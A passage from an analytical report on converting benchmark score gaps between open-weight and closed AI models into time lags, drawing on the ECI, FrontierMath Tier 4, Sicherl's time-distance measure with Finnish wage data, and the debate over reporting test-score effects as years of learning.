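| B (closed) | 6 | 90 | 20 | 55 | 76.0 |
| C (closed) | 12 | 94 | 40 | 67 | 83.2 |
| P (open) | 15 | 92 | 14 | 53 | 76.4 |

With equal weights, P scores 53 and B scores 55, so a closed model had already reached P's level in month 6 and P is 9 months behind. With 80% of the weight on X, P narrowly beats B, so the first closed model at P's level is C and the lag is 3 months. Marking Y out of 25 instead of 100 and adding up the marks would have the same effect as the 80:20 weighting, so changing the units alone can cut the lag by two thirds. Real indexes do change their tests over the years, and if this index's maintainers later dropped X because it was too easy, the lag would return to 9 months without the release of any new model.

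Fitting curves, as the ECI does, avoids some of this, since it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and steepness instead of treating all points alike. But the choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the frontier's estimated speed was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units a year. A gap of 0.3 units would be 8.4 months at the lower speed and 5.6 at the higher one, and dropping benchmarks would probably change the gap too. New results can also change old models' ECI scores, and therefore the dates when the frontier crossed a given level.

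The proof also assumes that different capabilities give different scores, which is false at the benchmark's ceiling. If a closed model reaches 100% in January and an open-weight one does in July, the lag in reaching the ceiling is six months. But by July the best closed models may be far more capable than the test can measure, and no rescaling of the scores can recover that progress.

### A benchmark that ran out in fifteen months

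FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which take specialists several days. Epoch AI published it in July 2025 with 50 problems and kept 48 of them private for testing. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.25% (three problems out of 48), according to the Manifold prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

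At that level the test could barely rank models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, though technical failures affected eight of its 48 attempts. On the ECI, Grok 4 and o4-mini are only half a point apart. Later scores were still noisy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus 6 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, but only four were the same.

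In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4.

Scores then reached the top within months. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table compiled mostly from Epoch AI's own test runs, has these results for the corrected set:

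| Model | Type | Date of test (2026) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 17 July | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 25 August | 29.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 30 August | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 22 September | 95.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 29 September | 100.0 |

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, but the available evidence suggests that this did not favour its models. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of its two runs, five were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also came within a few points of OpenAI's best scores.

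The top scores in the table are too close to rank the models. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem and GPT-6.1 Sol missed none. A model that solves problems of this kind 95% of the time would get all 41 right in about one run out of eight, so chance could explain the differences among the three closed models.

The 61-point gap between the open-weight Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-6.1 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. (Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 46.3%, but its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, was closed. A newer version of Qwen3.8 Max scored 34.1% a month later, solving five fewer problems, which shows how much scores on 41 problems can vary.) In July 2025 the gap could not have exceeded 6.25 points, because the best closed model scored only 6.25%. Most of the room for a gap appeared when closed models climbed through the steep middle of the curve, so the gap's growth doesn't show that the lag in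 months grew.

The lag is hard to measure from these scores because the models took different versions of the test. GPT-5.5 Pro is listed at 39.6% in April 2026, twelve weeks before Kimi K3's 39.0%, but GPT-5.5 Pro took the old version and Kimi K3 took the corrected one. The correction did not simply rescale the scores. When Epoch AI repaired two faulty problems in January 2026, some models gained a problem or two and others gained nothing. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in its early runs on the old version and 19.5% on the corrected one, but by the second result Epoch AI had also given models ten times as much text to work with. If other closed models also did better on the corrected version, one of them may have reached 39% before GPT-5.5 Pro did, and Kimi K3's lag would be longer than twelve weeks. Retesting the older closed models on the corrected version would show whether one did.

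GPT-6.1 Sol scores 100% on Tier 4, so the score gap there can only stay the same or narrow from now on, even if open-weight models fall further behind in months. An open-weight model that eventually scores 98% will have matched closed models of September 2026, and the dates will show its lag behind them. Measuring its distance from the closed models of its own day will require a harder test.

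## The same problem in wage and school-test data

Economists and education researchers converted gaps into time long before anyone compared AI models. Their data include clear cases where the gap and the lag moved in opposite directions because the growth rate changed.

### Three ways to measure inequality

The economist Sicherl proposed time distance, which is the time lag in years, as a measure of inequality to use alongside the usual ones. His ex-post version is the backward-looking lag, and his ex-ante version is the forward-looking lag. Policy can still influence only the forward-looking lag, because it depends on growth that has not happened yet.

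If men earn 1.4 times as much as women and men's wages grow exponentially at 3% a year, men are 11.2 years ahead. If men's wages grow at 5% a year, the same ratio puts them only 6.7 years ahead. For a given ratio, faster growth means a shorter lag.

Sicherl set out what happens to three measures when both groups' wages grow at the same rate and that rate changes:

| Measure | Growth speeds up | Growth stays the same | Growth slows down |
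|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | widens | widens | widens or narrows |
| Ratio | no change | no change | no change |
| Time distance | falls | no change | rises |

With a fixed wage ratio, the absolute gap is a fixed share of the wage, so it widens whenever wages rise and narrows only if they fall. Sicherl noted that when growth speeds up, three interest groups could use the same figures to argue that inequality is rising, unchanged or falling.

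When growth speeds up, the forward-looking lag falls immediately, but the backward-looking lag takes years to adjust, as in the example of the accelerating AI frontier.

Sicherl wanted time distance to supplement the other measures. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011), a working paper for the OECD, defined an "overall degree of disparity" that combines closeness in level with closeness in time.

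### Finnish wages, 1969 to 1981

His main example is the hourly pay of men and women in Finnish manufacturing. The wages below are in Finnish currency at 1970 prices, and the lags are backward-looking and given in whole years.

| Year | Men | Women | Absolute gap | Ratio | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5.24 | 3.66 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 11 |
| 1973 | 6.81 | 4.88 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 5 |
| 1976 | 7.37 | 5.37 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 7 |
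| 1981 | 7.38 | 5.63 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 11 |

Between 1969 and 1976, the absolute gap between men's and women's wages widened by more than a quarter, while the lag fell from 11 years to 7. Men's wages grew by 2.9% a year from 1958 to 1968 and by 5.2% a year from 1968 to 1976. Women's wages grew by 3.2% and then 5.8%. In the four years to 1973, women went through the same rise in pay that had taken men about ten years at the slower rate.

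The lag was shortest in 1973, when women earned 4.88, close to the 4.92 men had earned in 1968, just before men's wages sped up. The algebra predicts this turning point when the leader accelerates. After 1973, women were moving through the wage levels that men had passed quickly, while women's own wage growth was slowing, so the lag had already started to rise by 1976.

From 1976 to 1981 men's wages did not grow, and women's grew by 1% a year. Women were catching up by both the absolute gap and the ratio of men's wages to women's, but the lag went back up to 11 years.

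The lag grew from about 7 years to 11 because women's wages nearly stopped growing. If they had kept growing by 5.8% a year, they would have reached 7.12 in 1981, which men had earned in 1974, and the lag would have stayed at about 7 years. The stall in men's wages narrowed the gap but did not lengthen the lag. If men's wages had kept growing by 5.2% a year after 1976, they would have reached about 9.50 in 1981, and the gap would have been 3.87 instead of 1.75. The lag would still have been 11 years, because men had already reached women's 1981 wage in 1970.

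The Finnish data also show that a backward-looking lag can be a bad predictor of a wait. In 1969 the lag was 11 years, yet women reached men's 1969 wage in less than 6. They had still not quite reached men's 1970 wage in 1981, 11 years later. Moving the starting date by one year doubled the wait because women's wage growth slowed after they reached the first target and before they reached the second. Sicherl estimated that women would need 23 years to reach men's 1981 wage if their pay kept growing as it had since 1976, though his formula gives about 21 years at the 1.3% growth rate he used. Either figure is roughly twice the backward-looking lag in 1981.

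A shorter time to full equality also does not mean that the group behind is better off. Sicherl calculated that women's wages would equal men's in about 30 years at the growth rates of 1976–81, and in about 50 years at the rates of 1968–76. But wages grew faster in 1968–76, and by 2010 those rates would have given women almost five times the wage they would have had at the 1976–81 rates, which would have made them equal to men by then.

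### Lags on different indicators

Sicherl also compared the richer and poorer regions of Yugoslavia in 1971 on twelve indicators. The richer regions had 2.44 times as many passenger cars per person, which was the largest ratio but the shortest lag, at 4.1 years, because their car ownership was growing by 21.7% a year. The share of people in the labour force had the smallest ratio, 1.13, and the longest lag, 41 years, because it was growing by only 0.3% a year. Across the twelve indicators, the ranking by ratio was almost unrelated to the ranking by lag.

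The ranking by lag is still informative. Employment (a ratio of 1.35) and productivity (1.30) contributed about equally to the income difference between the regions, but the lag was 18 years for employment and 5 for productivity. Sicherl took this to mean that jobs were the harder problem. But the long lags are imprecise because they are calculated by dividing by very small growth rates. A rate that rounds to 0.3% could be between 0.25% and 0.35%, so the 41-year lag could be between 35 and 49 years.

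The same caution applies to comparing AI lags across benchmarks, since a long lag may only mean that closed models had been improving slowly on that test.

### Turning test scores into years of learning

Education researchers usually report the effect of a teaching programme as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. An effect size of 0.13 means little to most teachers or politicians, so many researchers divide it by the amount students typically gain in a year and report the result as months or years of learning.

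Some teachers and researchers favour converting test-score effects into school time. *Learning during COVID-19*, by the American test publisher NWEA, mentions a study in which teachers rated months of progress among the most informative ways to report a programme's effect. *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (2019) argues for using the conversion in development work. It found that students gained between 0.15 and 0.21 standard deviations of literacy in an ordinary school year, depending on the estimation method. A typical structured teaching programme was therefore worth 0.6 to 0.9 years of schooling, which implies an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations.

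In American schools, the same effect size corresponds to very different amounts of time depending on the students' age. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, calculated the average yearly gain in each grade from national samples for seven reading tests and six mathematics tests. The last two columns below show an effect size of 0.13 divided by the reading gains and by the two ends of their margins of error.

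| Grades | Yearly reading gain (standard deviations) | Effect of 0.13 in time | Range from the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.97 ± 0.10 | 7 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| 5 to 6 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 5 months | 4 to 7 months |
| 11 to 12 | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 26 months | 9 months to no limit |

An effect equal to seven weeks of progress in second grade equals more than two years of progress in twelfth grade. The twelfth-grade range has no upper limit because the true yearly gain could be zero. In mathematics, the estimated gain from grade 11 to grade 12 is 0.01, so the same effect would equal 13 years of progress.

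Hill and colleagues offered these gains as one of several yardsticks for judging an effect, not as a conversion table. The other yardsticks included the gaps between groups of students and the results of similar programmes. They warned that tests for older students may not match what schools teach, and that comparisons are weakest in the upper grades, where the set of students changes as some drop out.

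Even if the yearly gains are right, 26 months is too long an estimate of the lag. For a student 0.13 below average at the end of twelfth grade, going back one year accounts for 0.06 of the gap. The average gain in the year before that was 0.19, so the remaining 0.07 takes only a little over four months, for a total of about 16 months. Dividing the whole gap by the latest yearly gain overstates the lag here, as it does when the AI frontier is slowing.

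A test-score gap can also shrink as students get older while the lag in years grows. Hill and colleagues report that the reading gap between students who qualify for free or cheaper school lunches and those who don't was 0.74 standard deviations in fourth grade, 0.66 in eighth and 0.45 in twelfth. Counting back through the average yearly gains converts these gaps to lags of about 1.6, 2.5 and 3.0 years, so the lag nearly doubles while the gap shrinks by two fifths. This is a rough calculation, since the gaps and the gains come from different tests and each grade is a different group of children, but yearly gains drop enough in the later grades that the growth in the lag is unlikely to reverse with better data.

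Slowing growth also makes the forward-looking lag longer than the backward-looking one. Researchers at the University at Buffalo describe the gap in fourth-grade mathematics between Black and white students, about 0.9 standard deviations, by how long Black students would take to reach white students' current level. They start from the yearly growth of Black students, which is the right rate for a forward-looking lag. At the average gains that Hill and colleagues measured, 0.9 standard deviations is about 1.4 years of progress before the end of fourth grade but 1.8 years after it.

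### Why the critics reject the conversion

RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) summarises a study by two RAND researchers, Baird and Pane. In their example, a programme with an effect of 0.13 "might be said to impart 1.22 years of learning" in one school year. That number depends heavily on what counts as a typical year, even though it sounds easy to understand. Baird and Pane tried six methods on real data from a programme of personalised teaching. For reading in grades 1 to 10, the same measured effect ranged from 0.23 to 1.13 extra years depending on the method. In eleventh grade, where typical gains were close to zero, the results ranged from 37 extra years to a loss of 276 years.

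They recommend percentiles instead. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 would move an average student past about 5% of their classmates. This calculation doesn't need an estimate of yearly growth.

In *The Time Trap*, Betebenner and DePascale (2024) used test scores from four American states to check whether the conversion gives believable results for individual students. In one state, with about 65,000 students in each grade, roughly a third of third-graders made two or more "years" of progress in a single year. Among the top fifth of third-graders, about a quarter made no progress or went backwards. They consider these results impossible and conclude that the test scales can't support statements about months or weeks of learning.

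They accept, with some reservations about what it means, a statement such as "the average eighth-grader in 2023 scored the same as the average sixth-grader in 2019". That lag comes from two measured averages. They object when researchers fill in the periods between tests with an assumed rate of growth, and when readers take "two years behind" to mean that recovery will take two years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

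That distinction also applies to AI benchmarks. School researchers often have only a yearly gain to divide by, but anyone with a dated record of closed models' scores can look up when the frontier passed an open-weight model's score. Dividing an AI score gap by an average speed when those dates are available needlessly introduces the school researchers' problem.

School tests lack the stable unit that inflation-adjusted wages have. To put third-graders and eighth-graders on one scale, test makers have to link different tests, and Betebenner and DePascale point out that equally valid ways of linking them give different yearly gains. An AI capability index that links easy benchmarks to hard ones has much the same problem.

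Wages can also fall, unlike AI records, so a lag in wages can grow by more than a year in a single year. Finnish women's real pay dropped from 5.37 to 5.23 between 1976 and 1977, and their lag grew by 1.3 years.

The biggest difference is that the AI frontier moves in larger steps, relative to the gap, than wages do. In the Finnish data, the largest rise in men's wages in any year was 0.47, about a quarter of the gap between men and women at the time. Choosing a different date within that year would change a lag of several years by a few months. OpenAI's o1 raised the closed AI frontier by 6 ECI points in one day, nearly as much as the average gap of 7 points that Epoch AI later reported. Sicherl could also average growth over five to ten years, whereas recent AI lags are a few months long. The frontier may have moved once or twice in that time, or not at all, so a single release can make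 it seem to have sped up or slowed down.

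## Evidence from a single capability index

Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on the ECI. It found a lag of 3.5 months and a gap of 7 points in October 2025, and a lag of 4 months and a gap of 8 points in May 2026. At the speed Epoch measured, the frontier takes about six months to gain 7 or 8 points, so both lags are shorter than the gaps imply. In the May study, the mismatch comes from the rule for near-ties. In the October study, the lag and the gap mostly describe different periods.

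### Two studies with different designs

| | October 2025 study | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag (90% interval) | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 4 months |
| Average gap (90% interval) | 7 points (0 to 14) | 8 points (7 to 11) |
| Lag averaged over | scores | days |
| An open-weight model has caught up if | its score is not significantly lower | it wins in at least 5% of resampled data sets |

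When averaging the lag, Epoch AI weighted each ECI point equally in the October study and each day equally in the May study. It averaged the score gap over days in both studies. The October headline rounds the average lag down to 3 months.

In the October study, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which was 10.4 points below GPT-5. Epoch warned that this probably overstated the gap, because newer open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 didn't yet have enough benchmark results for a score.

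The warning was right, though gpt-oss-120b later scored slightly below DeepSeek-R1. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, two other open-weight models from before the October study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, score about 3 points above DeepSeek-R1. Including them reduces the gap on 30 October 2025 from 10.4 points to 5.3, and the lag from 10.4 months to 6.5. The most recent part of such a chart can therefore make open-weight models look further behind than they are if testers evaluate closed models first.

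### How fast the frontier rose

Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, covers the period since April 2024. Epoch later divided the data at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. The best models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year, but that rate is not the frontier's speed before September 2024, because Epoch tracked those models until February 2025, when reasoning models were already well ahead.

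The 14 and 15 are slopes of lines fitted to more than a year of data. A lag covers only a few months, and the frontier's speed has varied widely over periods that short. The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain (points) | Speed (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | o1 | 15.1 | 21.8 |
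| December 2024 to April 2025 | o1 | o3 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| April to October 2025 | o3 | GPT-5 Pro | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.4 | 21.1 |

Different cut-off dates would give different speeds, since a single release can add 6 points. But the last two rows show how far off a conversion can be. At the fitted speed of 14 points a year, a gap of 7 points is a lag of 6 months. The same gap would be a lag of just over a year at 6.8 points a year, and 4 months at 21.1.

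### Eight points and four months

The 8-point gap in the May study equals a lag of 6.4 months if the frontier gains 15 points a year, or 6.9 months if it gains 14. Both are close to Epoch's 6 months under the strict rule, which doesn't count ties as catching up, and much longer than the headline 4 months.

Repeating the calculation with the scores in Epoch AI's table and the strict rule gives an average daily gap of 8.2 points, in line with Epoch's 8, but an average daily lag of 7.0 months, a month more than Epoch's figure. These averages leave out GLM-5.1 because the table gives no access type for it. Counting it as open-weight lowers the gap to 8.1 points and leaves the lag at 7.0 months. Nothing in Epoch's description of its method explains the extra month. The strict lag and the 8.2-point gap are consistent with each other, since together they imply a speed of 14 points a year.

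The strict lag depends on tiny differences between scores, which may be part of the trouble. Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model from 27 January to 19 April 2026. It scored 148.22, just ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.13, so its lag counts from the next record, which GPT-5 set in August 2025. If Kimi K2.5 had scored 0.1 points lower, its lag would count from o3-pro's release in June 2025, and the average lag over the whole five months would be 8.1 months instead of 7.0.

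### What counts as catching up

Epoch uses a tie rule to try to deal with this. It compares the two models in many random redraws of its benchmark scores, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them.

The rule in effect adds points to the open-weight model's score, and it adds more when the scores are noisier. If the difference between two scores follows a bell curve, the open-weight model counts as caught up when it trails by less than about 1.6 times the typical error in that difference. For example, a model that trails by 2 points wins about 9% of the redraws if the typical error is 1.5 points, which counts as caught up, but only about 2% if the typical error is 1 point, which does not.

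Adding a fixed number of points to every open-weight score gives an idea of how large the bonus was. The table shows how this changes the average lag for January to May 2026, using the scores Epoch published with the study. Negative numbers mean that points were subtracted from the open-weight scores.

| Points added to open-weight scores | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| −3 | 10.1 |
| −2 | 10.1 |
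| −1 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 |

A bonus of 2 to 3 points reproduces Epoch's 4-month lag. Converting the score gap then gives a similar figure, because subtracting 2.5 points from a gap of 8 leaves 5.5 points, or 4.4 months at 15 points a year. The tie rule can therefore explain the whole difference between the headline lag and the strict lag.

Most of the drop comes from one comparison. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which held the record from August to November 2025, were 1.8 and 2.0 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. If those gaps count as ties, Kimi K2.5's lag starts in November instead of August. Because Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model for more than half of the study period, this change alone shortens the five-month average by 1.9 months.

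Epoch's rule reasonably avoids calling a model behind without sufficient evidence. But it resolves every uncertain comparison in favor of open-weight models, so 4 months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best estimate. The opposite rule, which would count an open-weight model as level only after a clear win, would favor closed models by about as much and give an average lag of about 10 months.

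The rule also makes the lag depend on how much testing Epoch has done. More benchmark results would make the scores less noisy, so fewer slightly lower scores would count as ties, and the reported lag would rise towards the strict one even if every model's estimated score stayed the same. A newly released open-weight model with few results can score especially far below a frontier model and still count as tied with it.

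### Averaging over scores or over days

The other difference between the studies, whether they average over scores or over days, hardly matters for 2026. With the strict rule and the May scores, averaging over the scores that open-weight models newly reached between January and May gives a lag of 7.4 months, compared with 7.0 when averaging over days.

Averaging over scores makes a large difference for the October study. No closed model in Epoch's September 2026 data is older than GPT-4, from March 2023, and no open-weight model scored higher than GPT-4 until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. Those 16 months make up just over half of the days between GPT-4's release and the end of October 2025. An average over scores leaves them out almost entirely, because it can only start at GPT-4's score, below which there is no closed model to measure from.

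The table applies the strict rule to the September 2026 scores and shows how much the results change. For the days before Llama 3.1-405B, it counts the lag from GPT-4's release. That lag is a minimum, because earlier closed models without an ECI score may already have reached the same level.

| Period | Average gap (points) | Average lag over days (months) | Average lag over scores (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
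| March 2023 to July 2024 | 9.9 | at least 8.1 | – |
| July 2024 to October 2025 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Whole period | 7.7 | at least 6.2 | 3.7 |

The average lag over the whole period is 3.7 months or at least 6.2, depending only on how it is averaged. The shorter figure is close to Epoch's 3.5 months. The match is partly luck, since Epoch used older scores and counted ties, but it suggests that the 3.5 months mainly reflects the time after July 2024. The 7-point gap reflects the whole period, including the 16 months when open-weight models were much further behind. Dividing 7 points by 3.5 months therefore gives 24 points a year, which was not the frontier's speed either before or after July 2024.

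Within the later period, the gap in points is consistent with the measured lag in months. At 15 points a year, the average gap of 5.4 points converts to 4.3 months, close to the measured 3.7 and 4.0 months.

The same early months help explain why Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models gives a longer lag on the same index, averaging seven months and ranging from four to 14. Every open-weight model to set a record since December 2024 has been Chinese, so the two comparisons now cover largely the same models. The 14-month maximum is also how long DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4 under the October study's tie rule. That wait barely affects an average over ECI points, but it raises an average over models or days.

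### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6

Epoch's data include a case where the gap and the lag moved in opposite directions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, it had the highest ECI score of any open-weight model, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest of any closed model. By 23 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 led the open-weight models and GPT-5.5 Pro led the closed ones. Epoch revised its scores between May and September 2026, so the table gives the gap under both versions. The lag, measured by the strict rule, is the same under both.

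| Date | Best open-weight | Best closed | Gap, May scores (points) | Gap, September scores (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 |

Between December and 23 April, the gap on the May scores grew from 7.0 to 7.8 points, while the lag fell from 7.5 to 5.1 months. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched closed models from just before OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.6 matched closed models from just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025.

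The speeds fit the rule for an accelerating frontier. The best open-weight score rose by 5.1 points between the two dates, or 13 points a year. The closed frontier had covered the same 5.1 points between April and November 2025, at under 9 points a year, so the open-weight lag in months shrank. But from December to April, the frontier gained 5.9 points, or 15 a year, so the gap in points grew.

On the May scores, the gap on 20 April was smaller than in December, but three days later it was larger. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April, when the best closed model was still GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap that day was 6.1 points. GPT-5.5 Pro then raised the frontier by 1.6 points. On the September scores, the gap is larger than in December on both dates.

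Epoch's revision of its scores changed the gap more than the events did. Between May and September, its estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro rose by 2.4 points and its estimate for Kimi K2.6 fell by 0.6, which widened the gap on 23 April from 7.8 points to 10.7, although neither model had changed. The lag stayed the same because both sets of scores put Kimi K2.6 between the same two steps of the closed frontier.

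These changes are within the uncertainty of the scores. The gap grew by 0.8 points on the May scores, but Epoch's 90% interval for the five-month average is 4 points wide. On the September scores, the gap grew by 4.1 points. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the 90% margin on that change is about ±4 points, so even the larger increase is barely distinguishable from zero.

The fall in the lag is no more certain. In the next table, the closed scores stay fixed while each open-weight score moves to the lower and upper ends of its 90% interval in the September data.

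| Open-weight model | Score (90% interval) | Lag at the low end (months) | Lag at the estimate (months) | Lag at the high end (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 146.5 (144.8 to 147.7) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6, 23 April 2026 | 151.0 (149.4 to 152.6) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the longest lag in its range, while the estimate for Kimi K2.6 gives the shortest lag in its range. If Kimi K2.6 were one point worse, which would make it no better than GPT-5, its lag would be 8.5 months and the lag would have grown since December. The two models illustrate how the score gap and the lag can diverge, but they are not firm evidence that this happened.

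### Kimi K3 and the models around it

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data up to the start of August. It scores 157.3, 5.2 points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's level, so Kimi K3's lag on release was 4.4 months. Dividing the gap by the lag gives a frontier speed of 14 points a year, the same as the slope of Epoch's fitted line. The lag would be 7.1 months at the low end of the interval for Kimi K3's score and 2.8 months at the high end.

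A day earlier, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which trailed by 10.5 points and 7.9 months. Kimi K3 halved the gap and cut the lag by three and a half months. No newer model of either kind had set a record by 2 August, so the gap stayed at 5.2 points while the lag grew to 4.9 months. The data excludes GPT-6 Astra and September's other closed models. Any of them that beat Claude Fable 5 will have widened the gap.

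GLM-5.2 also shows how much the choice of index matters. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, an online post that charts the ECI lag at each record-setting open-weight release, argues that the ECI is a better basis for measuring lag than the Artificial Analysis index, which the post calls rather crude. GLM-5.2 had no ECI score at the time, but on the Artificial Analysis index it had matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch has since given GLM-5.2 an ECI score of 152.0, below GPT-5.4's 156.5, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind at release, about twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

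The lag can also differ on an index built for one kind of skill. On the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's separate index for hacking, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. That is longer than Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months on the general index, but the two figures are for different models and dates, and the closed frontier may have been moving at a different speed on each index.

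## Evidence from score thresholds and matched models

Some researchers measure the lag directly from release dates instead of converting points to months. They either time how long open-weight models take to pass a set score after closed models do, or find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. Their estimates for the spring and summer of 2026 range from about 2 to 10 months and differ on whether the lag has been growing.

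### Clocks on seventeen benchmarks

In a 2026 study posted on the discussion site LessWrong, researchers set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually at every 5 percentage points. They measured the lag at each threshold as the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed thresholds on several benchmarks that DeepSeek-R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, so each of those thresholds gives a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers collected about 110 of these lags and plotted each at the open-weight model's release date.

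In the latest data, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the 8 benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on the 9 with public questions. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same results back to July 2024.

The method gives longer lags than measuring the lag on the day a new open-weight model is released. The table applies the method to the invented releases used earlier to define the lag. B and C are closed models, and P and Q are open-weight.

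| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | B, month 4 | P, month 6 | 2 |
| 104 | B, month 4 | Q, month 12 | 8 |
| 106 | B, month 4 | Q, month 12 | 8 |
| 108 | C, month 9 | Q, month 12 | 3 |

The researchers count each pair of models only once per benchmark, so the thresholds at 104 and 106 give a single datapoint. Q then contributes lags of 8 and 3 months, or 5.5 on average, although it was only 3 months behind on the day it came out. In the real data, one datapoint for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, is also a lag of about 10 months, even though the model was closer to the frontier than that, because it was the first open-weight model to reach a score that closed models had reached that much earlier.

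The data don't include thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed. Such thresholds are missing at every date, so the researchers can still compare today's lag with earlier ones.

### Rejected datapoints and lucky crossings

Few benchmarks have results for every leading model. The measured lag may be too short if testers skipped an important closed model, or too long if they skipped an open-weight one. The researchers rejected a datapoint when an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, in every case to include a datapoint it had rejected.

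A single missing test result can change the measured lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, but its set-up differed from the benchmark's official one, so the score was not comparable with the rest of the study's data. With an official score at about that level, the model would have reached several thresholds that closed models first reached in November 2025. That would have added several lags of about 5 months, and probably one or two of 8 or 9 months.

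A lucky score can also make a model cross a threshold early, and closed models have more chances of this because testers usually run more of them. In the earlier example, luck made the best score among five equally capable closed models about 7 points too high. With two open-weight models, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high. If both frontiers gain 4.2 points a month, the closed models cross a threshold 1.7 months early and the open-weight models 0.8 months early, which makes the measured lag nearly a month too long. The researchers acknowledge this bias but did not correct for it.

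### Why private tests give longer lags

The researchers suggest that open-weight developers let public benchmark questions into their training data, or tune their models to the tests. Private questions are harder to prepare for. But the difference in months does not measure any such advantage in points, because a one-point gap converts to more months of lag on tests where the closed frontier rises slowly.

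Other differences between the two groups of benchmarks could account for some of the gap:

- People who run private tests often send open-weight models to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Faulty hosting can lower the scores, which would make the lag too long.
- OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when their models took the tests. Either could make closed models cross thresholds too early.
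- All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are private, so the longer lag may partly belong to the subject.
- Only three of the public benchmarks and three of the private ones have a single tester who ran every model in the same way. Developers' own figures make up much of the rest.

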